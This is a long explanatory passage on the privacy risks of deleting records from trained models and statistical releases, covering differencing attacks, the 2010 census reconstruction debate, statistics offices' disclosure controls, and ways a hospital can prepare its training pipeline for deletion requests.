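A successful removal can expose the person it was meant to protect. If an organisation publishes an exact total before and after a deletion, anyone can subtract one from the other to find the deleted person's value, as with the sixth engineer's pay.

Deleting records from a model's training data can similarly reveal which records were removed. Outsiders usually have no comparison model for a membership test, but after a deletion, anyone with both the old and new versions can compare the two. If the old version predicts a passage about a beekeeper and a ladder better than the new one does, the passage was probably in the notes the hospital removed.

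This is a particular problem for deidentified data. Before the request, the patient's record was one of a million without names, and her neighbour had no reason to connect any of them with her. If she tells him she has asked the hospital to delete her data, and the hospital updates its model the following week, he knows to look for her record in the differences between the old and new versions. He could then test guesses about her, such as whether the deleted notes mention alcohol. Her request also makes the hospital link her name to notes it had kept separately.

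Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, accept that someone may knowingly take this risk to regain control over her data. She can do so knowingly only if she has been told about the risk, so the hospital should mention it in its reply before it acts.

An attacker sometimes needs only the new version of a model to tell what was removed. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that had forgotten whole classes, such as one of ten digits. Their attack starts from random noise and adjusts it to make the model as confident as possible that the image belongs to a given class. For a forgotten class, that confidence stays low. With access to the weights but no training data, the attack sorted classes into forgotten and retained with about 98.5 percent accuracy when one class was missing.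 It worked just as well on models retrained from scratch without the class.

With access only to the model's predictions, accuracy was about 77 percent. Zheng and colleagues compare this with 50 percent for random guessing, but by their definition of accuracy, labeling all ten classes "retained" would score 90 percent when one was missing. Only the results with access to the weights are convincing, and they matter most for rare conditions. If the patient is the only person with a certain disease in a diagnostic model's training data, removing her data removes the class, and anyone with the weights could notice that it is gone.

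### What a deletion reveals about everyone else

Cohen and colleagues show that deleting one person's data can also expose people who didn't request deletion. Suppose a hospital has five patients, aged 31, 44, 52, 67 and 80, and publishes their median age, 52. The oldest then asks for deletion. When the number of patients is even, the hospital reports the lower of the two middle values, so it now publishes 44, which is another patient's age.

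The paper's main theorem constructs a task that an organisation can perform once with strong differential privacy, but that leaks almost everything once people start deleting their data. This answers the objection that the fault lies with publishing a median, which always reveals somebody's value.

The dataset contains real records and dummy records that belong to the attacker. A fixed list of counting questions about the real records is divided into batches. Each release must give approximate answers to one batch, which is determined by the number of dummy records. For example, 300 dummies might select batch 10 and 270 select batch 9, with a margin so that a miscount of up to 10 doesn't change the choice. A single release answers only a small share of the questions, so the organisation can add enough noise to protect everyone.

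The attacker then deletes 30 dummy records. A perfectly retrained system has to do the task correctly on the remaining data, so it answers batch 9. Deleting another 30 gives the answers to batch 8, and so on until the attacker has approximate answers to the whole list. Earlier work had shown that such answers are enough to reconstruct nearly the whole dataset if the errors are small enough. As the dataset grows, the number of dummy records the attacker needs can grow arbitrarily slowly.

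Nobody would build this system, but the theorem shows that "the same as retraining from scratch", the standard most unlearning research aims for, doesn't rule out leaking patients' data. It doesn't show that retraining a hospital's language model does leak it. Cohen and colleagues also give a more ordinary example, a program that sorts numbers into two clusters and reports the average of each. Deleting a number can make another one switch clusters. If a cluster of four with an average of 10 becomes a cluster of three with an average of 8, its total has fallen from 40 to 24, so the number that left was 16. In their simulations, an attacker who deleted his own data points learned other people's values this way several times.

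Their remedy is a new requirement, which they call undeleted-safe. Suppose someone knows only the first output and the values of the deleted records. If he could produce for himself a convincing imitation of every later output, then the later outputs tell him nothing new about the people who remain. To meet the requirement, an organisation can:

1. find a set of totals from which it can calculate the result it needs
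2. release those totals once, with the noise that differential privacy requires
3. answer each deletion by subtracting the person's contribution from the released totals, without going back to the remaining data

For example, if the noisy total is 1,000.3 and a patient with the value 0.7 leaves, the new total is 999.6. This protects everyone who stays, and the error doesn't grow with the number of deletions. It doesn't protect the patient who left, because the difference between the two totals is exactly her value. Protecting her too would require differential privacy across all the releases together, and the error would then have to grow as deletions accumulate.

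The recipe works for statistics and simple models that a developer can calculate from a modest number of totals, but not for language models. For language models, the safest option is to train with a strong patient-level privacy guarantee from the start, because a deletion then produces no second version to compare with the first.

### Who can see both versions, and what batching does

Zheng and colleagues point out that operators usually overwrite the old model with the new one, so outsiders rarely have both. That is true when the model runs only on the hospital's servers, though hospital staff may still have access to backups. If the hospital has published the weights, outsiders may have kept the old model. Partner organisations may have copies too, and a user who saved the old model's answers can ask the new one the same questions.

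The hospital can reduce the risk by handling requests in batches. If an update removes one patient, every difference that isn't due to chance comes from her. If it removes 50, someone who notices that a passage about alcohol has disappeared doesn't know which of the 50 it described. Batching also reduces the number of releases. If an attack like Cohen and colleagues' needed 100 releases and the hospital retrained every 11 weeks, the attack would take about 21 years.

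Batching gives much less protection against someone who already knows what to look for. The neighbour who can describe the ladder accident can test that passage on both versions of the model, no matter whose data was removed at the same time. Someone who controls 49 of the 50 requests in a batch can account for those records and isolate the last one. Batching also leaves the patient's data in the model while the hospital waits to fill a batch.

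## How statistics offices handle the same conflict

National statistics offices hold identifiable records on whole populations, let researchers study them with names removed, and publish results that anyone can keep. They often let people see the answers they gave, but rarely delete a record on request. They can refuse because the law treats statistics differently from other uses of personal data, and because they control what information is released. The US Census Bureau's recent history shows how hard that control is to maintain.

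### Keeping names apart from content

Statistics agencies distinguish privacy from confidentiality, according to *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), an expert review by the US National Academies. Privacy means control over one's own information, and people give up some of it when they answer a census. Confidentiality is the agency's promise, in return, to use their answers only for statistics and never against them.

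Title 13 of the US Code turns that promise into law. It bars the Census Bureau from using census answers for anything but statistics and from publishing anything that identifies a person. Employees and outside researchers who have sworn to follow the same rules can go to prison for breaking them. The law doesn't define "identify", but the Bureau has come to read it as protecting people's characteristics as well as their names.

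Most staff don't need names. The files the Bureau uses to calculate its statistics carry one code for the person and another for the address. About a tenth of the 2010 records never received a personal code because the answers were incomplete or the Bureau had estimated them. The Bureau therefore couldn't find everyone's record by code.

New Zealand's statistics office, Stats NZ, runs the Integrated Data Infrastructure, which links tax, health, education and other government records about the same people. Researchers see the linked records with names and addresses removed. At the Australian Bureau of Statistics, staff who link records see names but not the content, and staff who analyse the content don't see names. A hospital could do the same by giving the linking key to a team that never works on the model.

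Approved researchers work on the deidentified files in a secure centre, which may be a locked room or a remote connection that doesn't allow downloads. Staff check each result before it leaves. Many offices organise these controls around the "Five Safes", a framework that began at the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS):

- **Safe projects:** is this an appropriate use of the data?
- **Safe people:** can the office trust these researchers to follow the rules?
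- **Safe settings:** does the place where they work prevent copying?
- **Safe data:** has the office removed enough detail for this use?
- **Safe outputs:** could the results reveal anything about a person?

The office considers the five together, so it can leave more detail in the data when controls on people and places are strong. The beekeeper's note would be too revealing to publish, but a vetted researcher could read it in a locked room.

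### Checking what leaves

The most common check on a result is a minimum count. Many UK centres require every published figure to be based on at least ten people. If a table shows that three patients on a ward have HIV, the office can combine that ward's figures with another's or suppress the number.

When a statistics office suppresses a number in a table, it usually has to hide at least one other. Suppose three wards have 3, 8 and 9 cases and the table gives the total, 20. If the office hides only the 3, a reader can recover it by subtracting the other two from the total. If the office also hides the 8, the reader learns only that the two wards have 11 cases between them.

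Stats NZ alters counts slightly by rounding them at random to a multiple of three. A count of 7 becomes 6 two times out of three and 9 otherwise, so it averages 7 over many tables.

Swapping changes the records before a statistics office makes tables from them. The Census Bureau used it from 1990 to 2010, exchanging the records of some households with those of similar households in other places. Households that stood out were more likely to be chosen. Swapping did not change the number of people in each block, the smallest census area. The Bureau kept the details secret, including the share of households it swapped, so *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (2025) reconstructs the method from official publications, court documents and conversations with employees.

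Finally, an office can add random noise to the published numbers. Differential privacy does this with a mathematical limit on what the results can reveal.

### Rebuilding the 2010 census from its tables

Each of these checks covers one table at a time, but a census produces many tables. The Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them about single blocks. Its staff and outside colleagues later tested whether an attacker could reconstruct the records from the tables, and reported the results in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023).

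A simple example is a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. One table shows that the resident was White, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. No table contains the whole record, but anyone can assemble it from the three.

For larger blocks, each published number gives an equation that the unknown records must satisfy, and software can search for records that satisfy all the equations. The team used 34 sets of tables to rebuild every resident's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. They also calculated how much any two solutions could differ. When ages are grouped, only one set of records fits the tables in 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker can do the same calculation with public data alone, and so can tell which blocks he has rebuilt exactly.

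The Bureau would never have released such a file, because its rules for individual records allowed only a 10 percent sample and no location more precise than an area of 100,000 people. It had applied looser rules to tables because it assumed that totals were safer than records.

The rebuilt records came from the swapped data and had no names. To attach names, the team matched the records by block, sex and age to lists that marketing and credit companies sold around 2010. They then checked the race and ethnicity inferred for each person against that person's real census answers. Of 166.1 million matches, 68.5 million, or 41 percent, were right. Because the commercial lists were poor, the team repeated the test with accurate names, addresses and ages from the census itself. That produced 267.8 million matches, of which 208.5 million, or 78 percent, were right.

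### How much of this is guessing

Critics replied that the Bureau had not shown how well an attacker could guess without the tables. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, examined an earlier version of the experiment, in which 46.48 percent of the rebuilt records matched somebody on the same block. In their simulation of 10,000 blocks, a randomly chosen age and sex matched some resident 52.6 percent of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on the block would be correct 77.8 percent of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9 percent, not far below the Bureau's result.

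Abowd and colleagues object that this method lets many guesses match the same resident, whereas theirs allows each person only one match. But their baseline supports the critics on the national figures. With accurate names and ages, guessing the most common race and ethnicity on the block is right 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 77.9 percent for the reconstruction. With the commercial lists, guessing is right slightly more often than the reconstruction.

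The Bureau responds that the national average is the wrong measure, and it instead compares results with and without one person's data. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7 percent of residents identified as White in 2020, so anyone can guess that a particular resident is White. The guess would be as good if she had never answered the census. The tables expose her answers only if they reveal something about her that nobody could have inferred from her neighbours' answers.

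The team therefore looked at the roughly 3.4 million people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on their block, who were the only resident there of their sex and age group, and whose block had only one possible reconstruction. The table shows how often an attacker with accurate names and ages would correctly infer their race and ethnicity.

| Source of the inference | Inferences made | Correct | Share correct |
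|---|---|---|---|
| Published 2010 tables | 2.42 million | 2.30 million | 95.2% |
| Commonest answer on the block | 2.42 million | 0.06 million | 2.5% |
| Random guess in proportion to the block's residents | 2.42 million | 0.49 million | 20.2% |
| Tables made after swapping 5% of homes | 3.19 million | 3.11 million | 97.4% |
| Tables made after swapping 50% of homes | 2.01 million | 1.57 million | 77.9% |
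| Tables made with the 2020 method | 0.67 million | 0.15 million | 21.8% |

The first row shows that the 2010 tables exposed real answers that guessing would have missed. Swapping protected about 0.9 million people in the group, for whom the attacker found no matching record, but failed for the other 2.3 million, who make up less than 1 percent of the population. Swapping half of all homes, which would damage many statistics, still left the attacker right three times out of four.

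Muralidhar (2022) also objected to the method in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, so any one of them proves little. This criticism is fair for exact ages, which the rebuilt records matched less than half the time, but not for age groups, where most blocks have only one solution. In *Escalation of Commitment*, Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024) now acknowledge that simple arithmetic on the tables rebuilds more than 90 percent of the population. They take this as evidence that the Bureau must have known in 2010 that such a reconstruction was possible and thought the risk small.

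They also call the confirmation step circular. Suppose ten White, non-Hispanic women aged 22 to 24 live on one block. The Bureau's procedure assigns ten names to their ten identical records at random and then counts all ten as confirmed because the names belong to women on that block with those characteristics. This is a good reason to distrust the national totals. But each person in the group of 3.4 million is the only one of their sex and age group on their block, so there is no one to confuse them with.

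The remaining dispute is about harm. Ruggles and Van Riper point out that age, sex and race are often available from voter registers and other public sources, and doubt that anyone would go to this trouble to get them. Abowd and colleagues reply that the same approach could reveal that a couple is in a same-sex marriage or that a child is adopted, but they did not try to rebuild household relationships. Muralidhar and Ruggles think the tables contain too little detail to do so reliably. The National Academies panel knew of no case in which anyone outside the Bureau had identified a person from the swapped tables.

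The critics are right that the headline numbers mostly measure how alike neighbours are, but the Bureau's tables did expose people who differ from their neighbours. A hospital that tests its model only on average patients could likewise miss the risk to the beekeeper, who is more exposed than they are.

### Differential privacy in the 2020 census

The US Census Bureau announced in 2017 that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 census. Its TopDown algorithm adds random noise to counts at every level from the nation down to the block, then adjusts the results so that no count is negative and the parts add up to the whole. State population totals stay exact.

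The US Census Bureau first set ε, the parameter that limits how much one person can affect the results, at 4.2 and published trial data so that users could judge the accuracy. After users complained, it raised ε to 10.61, then to more than 19, and finally to 39.91 for data about individuals. At that value the limit, e^ε, is about 2 followed by 17 zeros, so the formula alone guarantees almost no privacy. Muralidhar and Ruggles conclude that the 2020 census tables offer "neither privacy nor accuracy".

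The first half of that verdict is too strong. The last row of the table shows that the 2020 method cut the attacker's success rate to roughly that of random guessing, even at the Bureau's final settings. The formal limit covers the worst case over every statistic at every level, and an attack that uses only some of them learns much less. But this evidence of protection comes from a simulated attack, as it does for most AI models, and a better attack might succeed more often.

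*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* predicted that the Bureau's attack would work about as well on tables protected by the new method, because race is easy to infer from them too. The prediction was wrong for the most exposed group. It is reasonable for people who resemble their neighbours, but the Bureau never meant to prevent inferences of that kind.

*Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023) gives the first independent estimate of the errors introduced by TopDown and swapping. The researchers couldn't see the true counts by race, so they compared the TopDown and swapped versions of the 2010 census with a file of counts to which the Bureau had added random noise but made no adjustments. Because the noise averages zero, comparing counts over thousands of places shows how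 far off each version was. TopDown's errors were about as large as swapping's, and generally no larger than other census errors such as missed households. They could be large for places with few people, and they were larger for counts of Hispanic and multiracial residents. *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* reports that the two methods can push a statistic in different directions even when their errors are similar in size.

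Some of the results were impossible. Muralidhar and Ruggles list blocks with children but no adults, blocks with households but no people, and inhabited blocks entirely under water. The noise also delayed publication. The main demographic file came out in May 2023, whereas the 2010 version came out in the summer of 2011. The new file had 36 block-level tables, down from 73 in 2010. The pandemic delayed the first results, but the National Academies panel blamed the later delays mainly on the Bureau's decision to adopt the new method late and without a backup plan.

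### The 2026 ban on noise

The Census Bureau can no longer use the methods it used from 1990 to 2010 or in 2020 for new publications. *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order issued on 4 June 2026 by its parent department, the Department of Commerce, bans "noise infusion" from everything the Bureau publishes. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data. The Bureau must now prefer coarsening, which means giving less detail, for example by rounding or by grouping ages. It may suppress numbers only as a last resort.

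The department gave accuracy as its main reason. The order does not override Title 13, so the Bureau still has to protect people's answers and can do so only by publishing less. It accepts that small places and small groups are likely to lose the most detail. Abowd and colleagues had already considered suppression for 2020 and concluded that it would leave the data too poor for drawing voting districts.

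Data users have mostly criticised the order. Georgetown CCF, a health policy centre, objects in *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) that the department imposed it immediately, without public comment and over the agencies' technical judgment. APDU, an association of public data users, expects less privacy, less usable data, or both in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026). Johnson and Bowen compare the new rules to those of the 1980 census in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports from a statistics conference that the Bureau's leaders said in August that they were not discontinuing any products.

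The method for 2030 is still undecided. The Bureau plans to publish trial data for comment in mid-2027, and the Columbia Gorge News reports that the Bureau will test a final design in a 2028 dress rehearsal. The order doesn't affect data already released, and it doesn't cover reports that outside researchers produce in the government's secure data centres.

### When a person asks

The US Census Bureau's Age Search service gives a person or her heirs a copy of her census answers, and the National Archives opens everyone's records after 72 years. Statistics Canada also searches its census records for people who need their own, for instance to prove their age for a pension, and Canada opens the records after 92 years. The census records of England and Wales stay closed for 100 years. Australia preserves a person's named answers, for release after 99 years, only if she agrees on the census form.

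These services give people their own census answers, which the office has kept with their names. They don't cover the coded files that researchers use. In New Zealand, patients can request their health records from the health service that created them, and taxpayers can request their tax records from the tax department. They can't opt out of having those records linked in the Integrated Data Infrastructure.

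Deletion and opt-out are much harder to get. Answering the US census is compulsory, and Title 13 gives nobody a right to withdraw an answer. In the EU, Article 17(3)(d) of the GDPR lets a controller refuse erasure if erasure would make statistical work impossible or seriously impair it, the same test that applies to research. The controller must also meet the safeguards in Article 89, which require it to collect no more data than it needs, replace identifiers with codes where it can, and use data that doesn't identify people if that is enough for the purpose. Article 89 also allows national law to limit the rights of access, correction and objection on similar terms, and the UK has done so. Its exemption from access applies only if the published results identify nobody.

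The GDPR's preamble limits all of this to statistical work that produces aggregate data, which nobody may use to support decisions about a particular person. Regulation 223/2009, which governs Eurostat and the national offices when they produce European statistics, likewise restricts confidential data collected for that purpose to statistical use, unless the person clearly agrees to another use.

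An office can use the exemption only if it shows that erasure would seriously damage its statistics. The case is strong for a census, because governments use its totals to allocate money and parliamentary seats, and a count that leaves out everyone who objects is wrong. Deleting one person from a research file of a million would do no measurable damage, so an office that refuses has to argue from the combined effect of many requests, which some kinds of people may make more often than others.

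### Why offices don't reissue a table after a deletion

Even an office that deletes someone's record has good reason to leave its published tables alone. Suppose it has reported that 12 people in a village earn an average of 30,000. One of them asks for deletion, and the office corrects the table to show 11 people with an average of 28,000. Anyone who has both versions can calculate

12 × 30,000 − 11 × 28,000 = 360,000 − 308,000 = 52,000

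which is exactly what the removed person earned. Both tables would pass a minimum count of ten, so a check on each one separately would not catch the problem. Before the request, a reader knew only that she was one of 12 people with a certain average.

Rounding would give her only limited protection. If the office had rounded both averages to the nearest 1,000, the true total could be anywhere from 354,000 to 366,000 before the deletion and from 302,500 to 313,500 after it. Her income would then be between 40,500 and 63,500, which still shows that she earns far more than her neighbours. Adding independent random noise to each total would hide her better, but the Census Bureau can no longer do that.

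So the office deletes her record, leaves the old table in place, and omits her from the next regular edition. By then other people will have moved in or out and incomes will have changed, so the difference between the two editions will no longer reflect her data alone. A developer that replaces its model after each deletion runs the risk the office avoids, because someone could compare the old and new models to infer the deleted person's data.

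### When the output is a trained model

Researchers in secure centres increasingly want to take out a trained model instead of a table, but the output rules were not written for models. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that the centres' existing guidelines did not deal with models satisfactorily. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) notes that researchers could often train a model inside a centre but not take it out, so nobody elsewhere could reproduce their results.

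Two British projects have tried to fill the gap. GRAIMATTER produced guidance in 2022 for centres that want to release models, and SACRO later built tools that partly automate output checking. SACRO-ML, the tool for models, runs attacks on a trained model before release and reports how much information the model leaks.

One kind of attack is membership inference. Another gives the model everything about a patient except one fact, such as whether she smokes, and tests which value the model rates most plausible. If this works better for patients in the training data than for similar patients outside it, the model is leaking their records. The software can also examine a model's structure without attacking it, by counting how many patients each of its possible answers is based on.

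Some kinds of model can reveal individual records because of how they work. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares each new patient with the stored records of earlier ones, so a researcher who exports the model also exports those records. Support vector machines keep some of their training records too. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions, and the sorting can continue until a branch holds only one patient. Suppose one branch holds women in their fifties from one district who were admitted after a fall, and the model gives them a 100 percent chance of alcohol misuse. If only one woman in the training data fits that description, the tree reveals her diagnosis to anyone who can identify her.

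Researchers can protect a decision tree the way offices already protect tables, by setting a minimum number of patients per branch so that the tree stops dividing before it reaches individuals. SACRO-ML can flag risky settings, such as too low a minimum, before training starts, which spares the researcher from training a large model that the centre would then refuse to release. Neural networks have no branches to count, so the centre has to rely mainly on simulated attacks or on training with differential privacy.

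The checkers hold the training data, so, unlike outsiders, they can run the strongest membership tests. If a model fails, the researcher can retrain it more cautiously, or the centre can keep it and let others query it.

### What AI developers can take from this

A hospital could adopt most of the safeguards that statistics offices use. It could keep the linking key with a separate team, restrict the notes to vetted staff on machines that don't allow copying, and have someone outside the project attack the model before anyone else uses it.

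A developer might argue that the legal exemption for statistical purposes covers training, because the weights summarise millions of records. That could be right for a model that estimates how many hospital beds a region will need next winter, but it is a poor fit for one that drafts a patient's notes or predicts whether she misuses alcohol. A doctor will act on the result, and the GDPR's preamble excludes uses that support decisions about particular people. A statistics office can refuse deletion partly because it has promised that nobody will use the data against the person, and in the United States breaking that promise is a crime. Most developers offer only a contract or a privacy notice, both of which they can change.

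Staff in a secure centre can check each number in a table of 50, but nobody can clear a language model for release by looking through it, because it is too large. The 2010 census tables contained nearly 500 published statistics per resident, and although most of them overlapped, they were enough to rebuild the records. A model with 8 billion weights trained on a million patients has 8,000 weights per patient. This comparison does not prove that the model leaks more than the census did, because weights are not totals and an attacker can't simply solve them as equations.

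Developers most often give up control over access. A hospital that runs its model only for its own doctors resembles a secure centre, because it can log queries, filter answers and replace the weights. If it publishes the weights for any use, it can't take them back, just as a statistics office can't take back published tables.

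## Preparing a training pipeline to answer later requests

A hospital that expects requests like the patient's can make them much easier to answer by planning before it trains a model. It starts making the relevant choices when staff replace the names in the notes with codes, and it can't reverse some of them later.

### What to do with the linking key

The law doesn't oblige the hospital to keep the key for the patient's sake. The CNIL says a developer can even discard the details it would need to find someone who later withdraws consent, provided it warned people when they consented, for example that it wouldn't be able to erase their data from the model. But the CNIL also lets a developer keep identifying details if it uses them to give people a way to object, so the hospital can choose whether to keep the key.

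The hospital could give the key linking names to codes to a separate custodian, such as a records team that never works on the model. When the patient writes, the custodian passes only her code to the developers, who can then copy or delete all 40 notes. A thief would need both the notes and the key to put a name on every note. With only the notes, the thief would have to recognise her from the bees and the ladder. The key alone is a list of names and codes, which reveals little about a general hospital's patients but a lot about an addiction clinic's. The arrangement gives less protection against a court or the hospital's own managers, who can order the custodian to use the key.

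If the hospital destroys the key, nobody can steal or misuse it, but the developers can then find only the notes whose text the patient sends them, and they still have to deal with her letter. According to *ICO Gen AI consultation response*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects a controller to assess case by case whether it can identify someone. If it can't, the ICO expects it to offer that person easy ways to supply more details. Without the key, the developers therefore need a search tool and someone to run it.

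A compromise is to replace each name with a one-way code that the patient can regenerate, so that no table linking names to codes exists. Hashing the patient number alone is unsafe because there are too few possible numbers. An NHS number has ten digits, and the last is a check digit calculated from the others, so there are at most a billion. A modern graphics card can hash them all in about a second, and a thief could use the results to match every code to its patient number. Adding one secret string to every number before hashing prevents this, but whoever holds the string can still match the codes to patients, as TfL could with its salt.

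A safer version gives each patient her own random secret, such as a 128-bit number, which the hospital's app could store on her phone. The hospital labels her notes with the hash of the secret and deletes its own copy. There are about 3 × 10^38 possible secrets, too many to guess. When she wants her notes, she sends the secret, and the hospital hashes it and finds all 40. Someone who stole her phone could also request the notes, and if she lost the secret, she would be no better off than if the hospital had destroyed the key. The hospital would also need her secret again whenever it added new notes, so the method suits a single export better than a growing collection.

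For the hospital, the custodian is the best choice. The hospital keeps the original notes and could match them to the training set by their wording even without the key, so destroying the key would inconvenience patients more than it would protect them. A company that never needs names, such as the maker of a sleep-tracking app, has more reason to use individual secrets.

### A pause before training

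Removing the patient before training means deleting 40 files, but removing them afterwards may mean training the model again. The CNIL therefore recommends leaving a reasonable time between finalizing the training set and training on it, so that people can exercise their rights first, but it doesn't say how long. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping suggest letting people object before their data is collected, but don't mention a pause before training.

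The time limits for answering requests give a rough idea of how long training would be delayed. If the hospital told its patients on 1 March and accepted objections until the end of April, it would have until the end of May to answer the last ones and could start training in June. Besides its commercial drawbacks, the delay is a security risk, because the project needs the names or the key until it has dealt with the last objection. The hospital could then destroy the key if it was willing to rely on text searches to answer later requests.

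A pause helps only if people know about it. The hospital can write to its patients, but a company that copies web pages often has no contact details for the people they mention. The EDPB accepts public notice where contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, and gives the example of a developer that gathers 20 years of forum posts by people it can't contact. But a developer that fine-tunes a model on data from a closed group of 5,000 people, and has their names and email addresses, would have to tell each of them. The EDPB also calls it good practice to publish a searchable list of the scraped URLs and their collection dates. People could then look for pages that mention them without identifying themselves to the developer.

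A patient needs grounds to object under Article 21 of the GDPR, but the EDPB and the CNIL both suggest offering patients a discretionary right to object in advance without having to give a reason. When a developer relies on its legitimate interests, the EDPB lets this measure count in the developer's favour, provided the measure goes beyond what the law already requires.

### Lists of sources and people to exclude

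A developer can exclude whole sources without identifying anyone, so deidentification doesn't prevent it. The EDPB tells developers to leave out sites used mainly by minors, where the content is likely to be sensitive, and sites whose owners clearly oppose copying, for instance through a robots.txt file, which lists what automated visitors should not collect. It also suggests leaving out pages that require a login. But the owner decides whether a site opposes copying, and a forum's owner may allow scraping that one of its members objects to.

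Lists of people cover that case, but they need more identifying details than a name. In the CNIL's version, a person names particular sites and supplies the information that identifies her there, such as a username. A filter that dropped every page containing "Mary Murphy" would remove pages about thousands of other women and miss anything the person on the list wrote under a nickname.

The hospital's list is simpler. The hospital can record the patient numbers of people who object and remove their notes from every export before deidentifying it. It has to keep the list for as long as it trains models, and a stolen list would show who had objected. Hashing the numbers wouldn't hide them, for the reason given above, unless the hospital also added a secret value.

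An objection must also reach copies that the hospital has already shared. The CNIL recommends that organisations share datasets through an interface that records who downloaded what, and that their licences require recipients to pass on any deletion. The log also helps with access requests, because the Court of Justice ruled in January 2023 that a person can ask for the names of the recipients of her data, not only their categories. If the hospital has published the notes openly, it can't name the recipients or recall the copies.

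### Grouping records and building separable models

After receiving the objections, the hospital decides how to arrange the notes for training. Sorting them by patient into 20 shards reduces the retraining needed to remove one patient to 5 percent of a full run, but the hospital has to do this while it still has the codes. It could then keep only the shard numbers, but with those it could identify only which model to retrain, not which notes to delete.

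The order of data within a shard also affects how much retraining a deletion requires. Suppose the hospital adds a shard's data in ten slices and, at each stage, trains for one pass over everything added so far. The ten stages process 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 slices in total. Removing a patient from the last slice means repeating only the last stage, which is 10/55, or about 18 percent, of the work on that shard. For a slice chosen at random, the average is 70 percent. The hospital could therefore put the patients most likely to ask for deletion at the end. People who have already asked for a copy of their data are an obvious guess.

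A newer design lets a developer withdraw part of a model without retraining. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI presented FlexOlmo in 2025 as a way for organisations to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. Each organisation takes a copy of a public model and uses its own data to train an extra part, called an expert. The final model combines the public part with all the experts, and a component called a router sets how much each contributes to each word. The largest version had 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion were active at a time. Adding the experts gave an average relative improvement of 41 percent over the public model across 31 tests.

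The experts are trained separately, so deleting one and its router entry leaves the model that would have existed without it, unless someone has since tuned the router on related data. This is ideal when a whole clinic withdraws, but much too coarse for one patient. If the hospital had 20 experts trained on 50,000 patients each, deleting the one trained on her data would also discard what the model had learned from 49,999 other people.

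Still, the hospital could remove that expert on the day she made her request, run the model without it, retrain the expert without her notes and put it back. It would also have to keep every earlier version of the expert off its servers. Each expert starts from a public model that already writes fluently, which partly answers the objection that a twentieth of the notes is too little to train a language model.

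### Training with differential privacy

Grouping reduces the computation needed for removal, whereas differentially private training aims to leave too little of any one person in the model to need removing. The best-known language model trained this way from scratch is VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025. It has about a billion weights and was trained with ε = 2 and δ of about one in nine billion. Under that guarantee, a membership test with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent could detect at most about 0.74 percent of the protected items. When Google gave the model 50-token openings from its training documents, it found no detectable memorisation.

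The noise makes a model substantially less capable. Google put VaultGemma's usefulness at roughly that of ordinary models from five years earlier. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical tasks, it scored 68.0 percent, against 73.8 for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of about the same size. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11.2 percent against 39.8. The larger drop on TriviaQA is expected, because the noise hides whatever only a few texts contain, and obscure facts appear in few texts. A hospital's model would lose knowledge of rare diseases before knowledge of common drugs such as blood thinners.

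VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If the hospital used the same settings and each of the patient's notes filled one sequence, the guarantee would cover a note and not a patient. For someone with k notes, the limits become

ε(patient) = k · ε(note)

δ(patient) = δ(note) · (1 + e^ε + e^2ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

where ε on the right of the second line is the value per note. With 40 notes, the results are:

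| ε per note | ε for the patient | Most members a test could detect at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 5.5% |
| 0.17 | 6.8 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 20 | No limit |
| 2 | 80 | No limit |

At 0.1 per note, δ also grows about 510 times, which is harmless if it started at one in nine billion. A patient with a single note would have kept the full protection of ε = 2, so a per-note guarantee gives the least protection to the people who use the hospital most. These are worst-case limits, and a real attack may be much less successful than they allow, as the simulated attack on the 2020 census tables was, but the hospital couldn't offer the patient a mathematical assurance.

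Even ε = 4 is a weak basis for telling her there is nothing to remove. If a model trained without her notes would give a certain answer about her 1 percent of the time, the guarantee allows a model trained with them to give that answer up to 55 percent of the time.

To protect patients properly, the hospital would combine each patient's contributions to the model at each training step and cap the total. The ε it reports would then cover all 40 of her notes together. Alternatively, it could use at most five notes per patient at an ε of 0.5 each, for a total of 2.5, and discard her other 35. Either way, it must keep the codes until training ends.

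The hospital would also lose more accuracy than Google did at the same ε. Training adds noise once per step to the combined contribution of a batch, so the noise matters less in larger batches. Google could fill very large batches from trillions of tokens, but the hospital has only a million patients, so larger batches would include each patient more often, which offsets some of the gain. The practical course is to start from a public model and apply private training only to the notes.

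### Protecting the data before training

Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, put the protection in the data instead of the training procedure. They call the method EUPG, and it works in four steps:

1. The developer makes a protected copy of the training data.
2. It trains a base model on the protected copy.
3. It fine-tunes the base model on the original data to recover accuracy, and puts the result into use.
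4. When someone asks for deletion, it removes her original records, goes back to the base model and fine-tunes again on the originals that remain.

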